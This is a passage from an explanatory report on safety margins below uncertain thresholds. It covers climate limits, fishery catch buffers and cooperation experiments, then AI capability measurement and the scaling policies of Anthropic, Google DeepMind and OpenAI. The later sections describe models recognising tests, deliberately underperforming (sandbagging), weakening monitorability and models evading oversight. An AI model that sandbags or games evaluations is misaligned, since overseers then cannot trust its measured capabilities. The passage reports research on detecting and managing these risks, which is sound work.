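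If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a limit at the midpoint of 450 has an even chance of being too high, while a limit of 350 has no chance of being too high. But setting the limit at the bottom of the range is cautious only if the bottom is low enough. If the ice sheets could become unstable at 330, a limit of 350 is not cautious. The method also ignores how hard the limit is to meet. Carbon dioxide was already above 350 when the limit was proposed, so meeting it would have meant removing carbon dioxide from the air.

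### Catch limits for fish

Fishery managers on the US west coast accept much more risk, but they calculate it. They first estimate the overfishing limit, the largest catch that a fish stock can sustain. Nobody can count the fish directly, so the estimate comes from a model and may be badly wrong. The managers then reduce it to an "acceptable biological catch" using two numbers defined in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026). Sigma measures how uncertain the estimate is. P* is the chance they will accept that the permitted catch exceeds the true overfishing limit, and it can be at most 45 percent.

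If the true limit follows a lognormal curve centred on the estimate, the calculation is:

acceptable catch = estimated limit × e^(z × sigma)

Here z is the value below which a share P* of the standard normal distribution lies. When P* is 45 percent, z is −0.12566.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Pacific Sardine Specifications and Management Measures for 2026–27* (2026) provides an example. The estimated overfishing limit was 4,645 tonnes, sigma was 2.0 and P* was 45 percent:

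4,645 × e^(−0.12566 × 2.0) = 3,613 tonnes

The buffer is 1,032 tonnes, or about 22 percent. The council then set a lower annual limit of 2,200 tonnes under a plan to rebuild the stock.

Scientists estimate sigma from the scatter among past assessments. They often assess the same stock several times over the years, and each new assessment revises the earlier figures. In *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (2011), Ralston, Punt and colleagues used these differences to estimate a sigma of 0.36 for the stocks with the best data, which means about two-thirds of estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

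Privitera-Johnson and Punt warned in *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) that this method might underestimate the uncertainty, because it compared estimates of past fish numbers, while a catch limit applies to the future and also depends on how hard a stock can be fished. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's scientific committee raised sigma to 0.50 (*Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values*, 2019). It kept an earlier practice of doubling sigma for stocks with less data and quadrupling it for those with the least, which gives the sardine's 2.0. The new analysis did not test those multiples.

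Scatter may also understate the error because assessments that use similar models and data can agree and all be wrong, much as criticality experiments with the same fuel share errors.

The committee also decided that sigma should grow by 7.5 percent of its starting value each year as an assessment ages, except for the stocks with the least data. For a stock with good data, the buffer grows from 6.1 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the tenth, unless a new assessment resets it. The sardine got the highest sigma partly because there was no new assessment for 2026–27 and sardines have a short generation time, so old figures soon become unreliable. None of the buffers in the earlier sections grew automatically as the evidence aged.

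A 45 percent chance of exceeding the limit is high for a buffer. If managers applied the same standard to the ice sheets, they would allow carbon dioxide to reach 440 parts per million. For the sardine, reducing the chance to 5 percent would mean cutting the catch by 96 percent, to about 173 tonnes. The higher risk is tolerable mainly because overfishing for a year or two does not usually destroy a stock, and managers can lower the catch after the next assessment. They could not correct the mistake afterward if crossing the threshold were irreversible.

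The method separates the scientific question from the political one. The scientific committee sets sigma and the council chooses how much risk to take, so a proposal to take more risk is easy to see. Catch limits for several important stocks fell after the age-dependent buffer came in, partly because of the buffer and partly because new assessments found fewer fish. The limit for canary rockfish fell by 58 percent between 2020 and 2025. The National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025) therefore considered raising the maximum P* from 45 to 49.9 percent. For a stock with a sigma of 2.0, that would shrink the buffer from 22 percent to about 0.5 percent. The maximum was still 45 percent in the council's April 2026 analysis.

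### Can groups stay below an uncertain threshold?

Even if everyone agrees on the best limit, they may not keep to it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, the first 10 at €0.10 each and the other 10 at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool held too few chips, every member lost €15. The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

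In some groups, the students knew they needed 150 chips. In others, they knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had paid. Such a group would do best by buying all 200 chips, which would leave each member with €30, including a €20 reserve that they could not spend on chips. If nobody bought any, each would end up with €16.

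Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached it. When the threshold was uncertain, nine of the ten groups bought so few chips that they were certain to lose, and the tenth had a 93 percent chance of losing and lost. On average, these groups proposed a target of 166 chips but bought only 77, while the groups that knew the threshold bought 151. When the students knew the threshold and only the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached the threshold.

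Uncertainty about the threshold can make cheating profitable because it reduces the effect of a single chip on the chance of loss. When the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else has paid their share, a student who holds back one chip saves €0.95 (the price of €1 less the €0.05 it would have returned) and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the others have bought their full share, holding back one chip still saves €0.95 but adds only 1 percentage point to the chance of losing €15, which costs €0.15 on average. The saving equals the average loss when the range of possible thresholds is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

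Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and ten groups for each. (The results for the narrowest and widest match the earlier experiment exactly, so they probably come from the same groups.)

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
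|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down roughly where the theory predicted. The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss, but no group in the third or fourth row had any chance. Slightly better knowledge of a threshold may therefore have no effect on behaviour until the range of possible values is narrow enough, and then have a large effect.

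How narrow the range must be for cooperation depends on the stakes. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been a width of 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough. The experiments therefore show that uncertainty defeats cooperation when players expect to lose less by cheating a little than they save, which may not be the case for a sufficiently terrible catastrophe. Players would also have to believe the catastrophe was real, which the students never had reason to doubt.

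The games are weak evidence about governments for other reasons too. The students were anonymous and equally rich, and could not inspect or punish each other. Each group played for money only once, after some practice rounds. Governments negotiate for decades, differ greatly in what they stand to gain, and can use sanctions. In Barrett's theory behind the games, the threat of catastrophe is enough to enforce an agreement when the threshold is known. Barrett and Dannenberg think that treaties on uncertain thresholds need enforcement such as trade restrictions, because fear of the threshold will not be enough. They point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

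Diekert objects that this sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds comes from playing the game only once. The students started in danger and had to pay to get out of it, whereas the reservoir users start at a level they know is safe and can agree to stay there without knowing where the limit is. An agreement not to go beyond what anyone has already tried may be easier to keep than one that requires everybody to retreat. But it isn't guaranteed to last, because a user who expects the others to drain the reservoir still has good reason to drain it first.

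## Measurements of AI systems: how far tests can miss true capability

Fishery scientists can quantify the typical error in their estimates because they have assessed the same stocks many times. Setting a buffer below an AI capability threshold requires similar error estimates. Researchers have measured the statistical error in a few capability scores quite carefully, but they know much less about abilities that a test fails to bring out, and almost nothing about how often a model might do badly on purpose.

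### Time horizons

The best-studied measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. "Length" means how long a human expert would take, not how long the model takes. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks against the clock, has each model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve:

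chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80 percent of 3-hour tasks and 10 percent of 108-hour tasks. The 10 percent figure may matter more for safety, because someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying. But METR's task set in early 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so a figure for 108 hours would be a guess. Repeated attempts also help less than one would expect from the average success rate, because on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third.

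The table gives METR's estimates for five models, from oldest to newest. The first four come from METR's January 2026 update, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.7 |
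| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The upper end is what matters for a buffer, since the worry is that a model is better than its score. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, which left too few hard ones to measure its limit precisely.

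Most of this error comes from the choice of tasks. METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and estimates that the selection can often change a time horizon by a factor of two in either direction. When METR enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although the models had not changed.

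The intervals leave out some other errors. Fitting other, equally reasonable curves would lower recent time horizons by up to 35 percent. Dropping the tasks that are public online cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about 7, though METR suspects this mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. The human times are also uncertain, because in January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. It thinks correcting errors in these times might lower the best models' figures by about 30 percent, but it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60. Nuclear analysts keep a residual allowance for errors they haven't yet discovered. In March METR fixed an error of this kind in its own curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent.

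Most of METR's corrections would make the models look weaker. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found one that makes them look stronger. Accounting for people who attempted a task and failed raises time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The same analysis found that a systematic error in the human times could change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. Researchers therefore know how fast the models are improving more precisely than they know how capable the models are now, but a buffer depends on current capability.

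Time horizons are also an uneven scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder. A safety factor of 2 on time horizons would therefore add very little margin in that range and much more above it.

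The number also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. So the margin for a limit on help with biological weapons can't be based on a programming test.

### Why measurement is getting harder

In May 2026 METR put a notice on its chart that time horizons measured above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

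Calibrating long tasks takes a lot of specialist time. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, and the models would keep improving in the meantime. Human performance is also becoming a poor baseline for measuring models. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

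Some abilities can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results like these are informative, but they depend on the judges, and there is no standard way to calculate an interval for the uncertainty this adds.

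Measuring rare successes or failures takes many tasks. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1 percent of them mislabelled. The same arithmetic applies to showing that a model *can't* do something. An evaluator would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that the model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Similarly, 59 criticality experiments are enough for a claim about the worst 5 percent.

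The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI publishes it, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, and then reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. A gap of about a point is evidently too small to mean much. An uncertainty interval based on the scatter between benchmarks can't cover faults that the benchmarks share, such as a bias toward questions that are easy to mark. The points are also hard to interpret, because nobody can say what a model scoring 180 could do that one scoring 174 couldn't.

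### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the main tasks and checks whether the model was allowed enough text to work with and whether the model gained any of its score by cheating. This process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

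METR measured part of the elicitation error when it moved to new evaluation software in January 2026. It ran five models on its old tasks under both systems:

| Model | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

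Some of these differences are chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did score significantly better with the old software. For the three models that METR also compared on the enlarged task set, the two systems gave nearly the same time horizons. This is reassuring about ordinary differences in set-up, but it doesn't show how far a model could get with a team that spent months on one dangerous task, because both systems came from the same evaluators working to the same short schedule. The measured difference of up to about 50 percent is therefore a lower bound on how far a test can miss true capability.

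People may also improve a model after the test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Matching most techniques would have taken more than 5 times as much training computation, and matching some would have taken more than 20 times as much, while fine-tuning a model typically cost less than 1 percent of its original training. These figures are now dated because developers build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into models before release, so a test today probably captures most of the easy gains of 2023.

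More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for solving problems, and the loss doesn't register what it adds. Kaplan sets the loss beside a score on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

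| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the difference equals about a year of progress at the frontier. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Even thorough testing of GPT-4o would have given a poor idea of what the same quality of pretraining could support a few months later.

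That gives a rough range, from a few points to about twenty. It is an imperfect measure of how much a model's capability can grow after a test, because these were new products from well-funded developers, and an outsider who obtained a model's weights would probably achieve less. But an outsider might also aim at something narrower, and these figures don't measure how much a particular dangerous skill would improve with further training.

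### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a beam in a laboratory, an AI model can often tell that it is being tested. In November 2026 METR published work by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, who used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests (which look at how a model behaves) and 36 capability tests. Recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like bait.

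This is a serious problem for alignment tests, since a model may behave well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. For capability tests, the danger is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The METR study shows that models increasingly have the information they would need to sandbag, but not that they do so.

In December 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported on a game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team trained several models, some of which would sandbag, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the hidden ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. That hardly matters if the aim is only to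 measure how capable a model is, so the result is a good argument for including further training in any test that decides whether a model is under a limit. However, people had trained the sandbagging models to underperform, and a model that learned to do so on its own might respond differently.

No one has measured the size of the error, and doing so would be difficult because a model that successfully hides an ability gets the same score as a model that lacks it. Evaluators can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than its researchers had expected.

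### The size of one step

Even a perfect test of the current model would not show how capable the next one will be. On METR's older task set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a time horizon of 86 minutes, Opus 4.1 had 114, Sonnet 4.5 had 122 and Opus 4.5 had 289. Each new model's time horizon was 1.1 to 2.4 times its predecessor's. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by two and a half months and raised the time horizon from about 5 hours to about 12.

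Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. By early March, Cotra already considered that forecast much too conservative. The 12 hours is not a precise figure, and the intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap, so on those numbers alone the step could have been close to nothing or more than tenfold. (The true uncertainty is smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks, and a task set that flatters one will tend to flatter the other.)

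The average pace of progress gives a first estimate of how much capability will increase from one model to the next. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model released two months after its predecessor should have a time horizon about 1.5 times as long, and one released after six months about 3.2 times. But Opus 4.5 followed Sonnet 4.5 by about two months with a time horizon 2.4 times as long, so a buffer based on the average would have been too small. On the Epoch index, the November record was 5 points above the previous one, so a single release added about four months' progress.

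Past steps in capability predict future ones only if the pace of progress holds. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use reinforcement learning most easily. Epoch AI cautions that other skills may not have sped up in the same way. The measured size of steps in general ability may therefore not apply to the specific abilities that worry regulators.

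### Training computation as a substitute for tests

A limit on training computation avoids most of these difficulties. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training, and the model can't influence the result. But the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods make training about six times as efficient each year. If that is right, a training run of 10²⁵ operations today produces roughly what 6 × 10²⁵ would have produced a year ago, or 36 × 10²⁵ two years ago. A tenfold margin below a limit on computation would disappear in about 15 months, even if everyone obeyed the limit.

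Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan says that public estimates of their computation have typically been too high. An outsider judging these models by their computation would have overestimated the amount used and underestimated how much capability that amount could produce. Kaplan still considers computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so restricting it could slow progress even though it is a poor measure of progress so far.

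One remedy is to count effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods, so that regulators can compare models from different years. The adjustment depends on an estimate of how fast methods improve. If the estimate were sixfold a year and the true gain were fourfold, the adjusted figure would be 2.25 times too high after two years. An average rate also misses the sudden improvements that a buffer is meant to cover.

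OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better pretraining methods. Kaplan welcomes the contribution but sees three drawbacks. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a developer can shift it by changing its training or the format of the evaluation, and a cap might push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. GPT-4.5 illustrates the first drawback, since it had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models in the table but scored 12 points below o3. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not the values.

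### Tests that overstate the danger

Elicitation errors and sandbagging can let a dangerous model pass, but tests can also make a model look more capable than it is in practice. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most real work. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring covers the whole result rather than only what a program can check. Its figures for how long tasks take humans come from people new to the task, who take longer than someone who knows the project.

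*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long. METR fits its curve as if all tasks of a given length were equally hard, but some are much harder than others, and the hard ones shorten the time horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) claims an even larger gap. Naam compared figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use with time horizons inferred from the Epoch index. At 80 percent success, the inferred time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are too rough to use as corrections, because the index-based time horizons are only inferred and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. They do suggest that a benchmark score can differ greatly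 from everyday usefulness.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of those without it completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. AI models were already doing very well on written biology tests by then, so those tests were a poor guide to how much the models would help a beginner in the laboratory.

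The trial does not rule out a real effect. So few people in either group finished the core set of tasks that only a very large benefit would have been detectable there. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their success rate. The participants were also beginners, and AI might help trained biologists more or less than it helped them. Trials like this take months to run and analyse, and at the rate METR estimates, time horizons have doubled several times since the summer of 2025, so the result applies to models much weaker than today's.

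## Buffers set by AI companies, regulators and treaty drafters

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it could do half of a set of tasks designed to detect early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model became too capable for its level's security measures.

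Because models grow in steps and thorough tests are slow, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of ability that worried it. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute and promised to run the tests after every fourfold increase. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

### What the sixfold buffer covered

Anthropic wanted the buffer to be larger than the interval between tests, so that training could safely continue while a test was under way. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the tests turn positive at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test, at about 400 units, is positive, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 (600/400) before the model becomes dangerous.

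Because both numbers are ratios, we compare them by their logarithms:

buffer in test intervals = ln 6 / ln 4 = 1.3

At least one test is therefore certain to fall inside the buffer. If the tests fall at random points on the scale, there is about a 29 percent chance that a second will too. The aircraft rule, which gives inspectors two opportunities to find a crack, would have required a test after every 2.4-fold increase.

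The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, used the same method with a longer interval. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase, and to design tests that a model would trigger before it came within a sixfold increase of a dangerous level. The last row of the table shows an option that Anthropic suggested for more dangerous levels, on the assumption that the buffer stays the same.

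| Policy | Test after every | Buffer | Buffer in test intervals | Room left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 6× | 1.3 | 1.5× |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 6× | 1.0 | none |
| Anthropic, higher levels | 2× | 6× | 2.6 | 3× |

This arithmetic doesn't depend on how well anyone knows where danger begins. In Anthropic's version, the remaining factor of 1.5 had to cover everything else, including the time a test takes, abilities the test missed, and a threshold in the wrong place. Overlooking just one of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied would usually have used up that entire factor.

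Anthropic tried to account separately for abilities its tests might miss. It promised to test with close to the best techniques it knew, and it counted a model as level 3 if further work could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found some tests on which standard techniques might have raised the model's score slightly.

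A sixfold buffer also assumes that testers can tell when a model is at a sixth of the dangerous level, and nobody had built a model at that level. Anthropic wrote that it was to some extent "building the airplane while flying it". If a model triggered a test, the policy allowed the company to conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a harder one, and resume training after revising the policy. That conclusion would sometimes be right, but the people drawing it would be the ones who wanted to resume training.

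### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic removed the sixfold figure in October 2024. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence. From then on, testers had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further training and research would change the results. Instead of relying on tests chosen in advance, the company now had to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold.

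The second of these reasons is weaker than it looks. The science of evaluations was immature, but Anthropic had based the sixfold buffer on the fourfold interval between tests, which it kept. It could have kept a buffer of at least fourfold and added an informal allowance on top. With a smaller buffer, a model could go from below the buffer to above the threshold between two tests. The company did lengthen the time between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones.

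Critics objected that a promise to act once a model reaches a given level means less if the company decides case by case whether it has. They also pointed out that the chief executive, who approves the decision, has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. Others replied that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive would review only a case that the responsible team had already made.

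### From fixed safeguards to a "strong argument"

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, reporting that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high, and slower studies, such as a long laboratory trial, gave ambiguous results and finished after stronger models were out. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

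When Anthropic could neither rule out nor confirm that a model was dangerous, it put the stricter safeguards in place anyway, as it did in May 2025 with its level 3 protections. This worked as a kind of buffer, because the safeguards took effect before the danger was proven. Anthropic says it could introduce them alone and at reasonable cost, which made the buffer affordable.

Anthropic did not expect this to remain true at higher levels. A RAND report had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in by the time models became this capable, but the political climate had turned against regulation. It also argues that if one developer pauses while others with weaker protections carry on, the world may end up less safe.

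The current version of the policy, from July 2026, therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" at each threshold. This replaces a list of fixed safeguards for future models, which Anthropic came to see as too rigid. For instance, if AI systems could sabotage a company's safety work, the developer should argue that the systems will not do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely.

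The new standard is stricter than the old one in one respect, because the developer has to show that the system is safe. A strong argument may well include a margin, but the standard doesn't specify how large a margin would be enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

Anthropic's commitments to delay development now depend on its competitors as well as on the danger. If it has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it can too. The remaining case, in which some competitors are close to having such a model and are careless, is the one in which Diekert's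 reservoir users take too much. In that case Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gave the change a mixed review in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also values the risk reports that Anthropic must now publish every three to six months, although these rely largely on the company's own account. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the announcement, predicts that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some readers. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises.

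### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind still uses the term "safety buffer" but has dropped the sixfold figure. The main capability thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each level has an alert threshold set "marginally earlier", to flag that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off the alert, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response.

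The reasoning is the same as in 2024, but the size of the buffer is left to judgement and assessments are less regularly spaced. The company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version only if that version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier conclusion. The alert threshold therefore has to allow for the gain in capability from one release to the next, which has recently varied a great deal.

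Google DeepMind can change the buffer in either direction. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the alert thresholds. It may also update a threshold if a model sets off an alert but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Nuclear plant operators did something similar when better calculations showed that their safety margin was larger than they had thought. Unlike Google DeepMind, which approves its own calculations, the operators needed a regulator to approve theirs.

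The framework's one clear reason for caution in its tests is that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company's testers do. It makes an exception for AI research because Google does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that than it does. For this risk, Google may therefore also use evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own work. The exception makes sense for abilities that a test fails to bring out, but the next model may still be much better at AI research, however carefully Google has measured the current one.

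In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which concern "significant but not severe" harm. There are two so far. The first covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would fall short of severe harm. A model reaches the second if it is so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

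The tracked levels are not themselves buffers, though they are easily mistaken for them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, explains that an alert threshold warns that a model may be approaching a critical level, while a tracked level is a threshold in its own right, with its own assessment and safeguards. The tracked level for weapons may still work as a buffer in practice, because a model that can help with a severe attack could probably have helped with a smaller one earlier. The tracked level for evading oversight may not, because the critical levels in the same category concern the ability to speed up AI research, which a model could acquire before it can evade oversight.

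The reviewer welcomes the earlier layer of protection but finds both definitions too vague. The framework doesn't define the difference between significant and severe harm, so nobody outside the company can tell how far apart the two weapons thresholds are. It also doesn't specify which tests would determine whether a model can undermine human control. The reviewer considers this threshold arguably the most important of the new ones to get right.

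### OpenAI and the Astra model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets no numerical buffer and has no direct equivalent of an alert threshold, but several of its rules partly serve the same purpose. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, the framework suggests either finding a way round this or using a cautious upper estimate of its true score. OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before formally deciding that it has.

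OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of risk. At the High level, OpenAI needs safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has specified them. An earlier version also had Low and Medium levels, which triggered no safeguards. OpenAI dropped those levels because they played no part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, describes this as a loss because the lower levels gave people a scale for thinking about and discussing how close a model was to danger.

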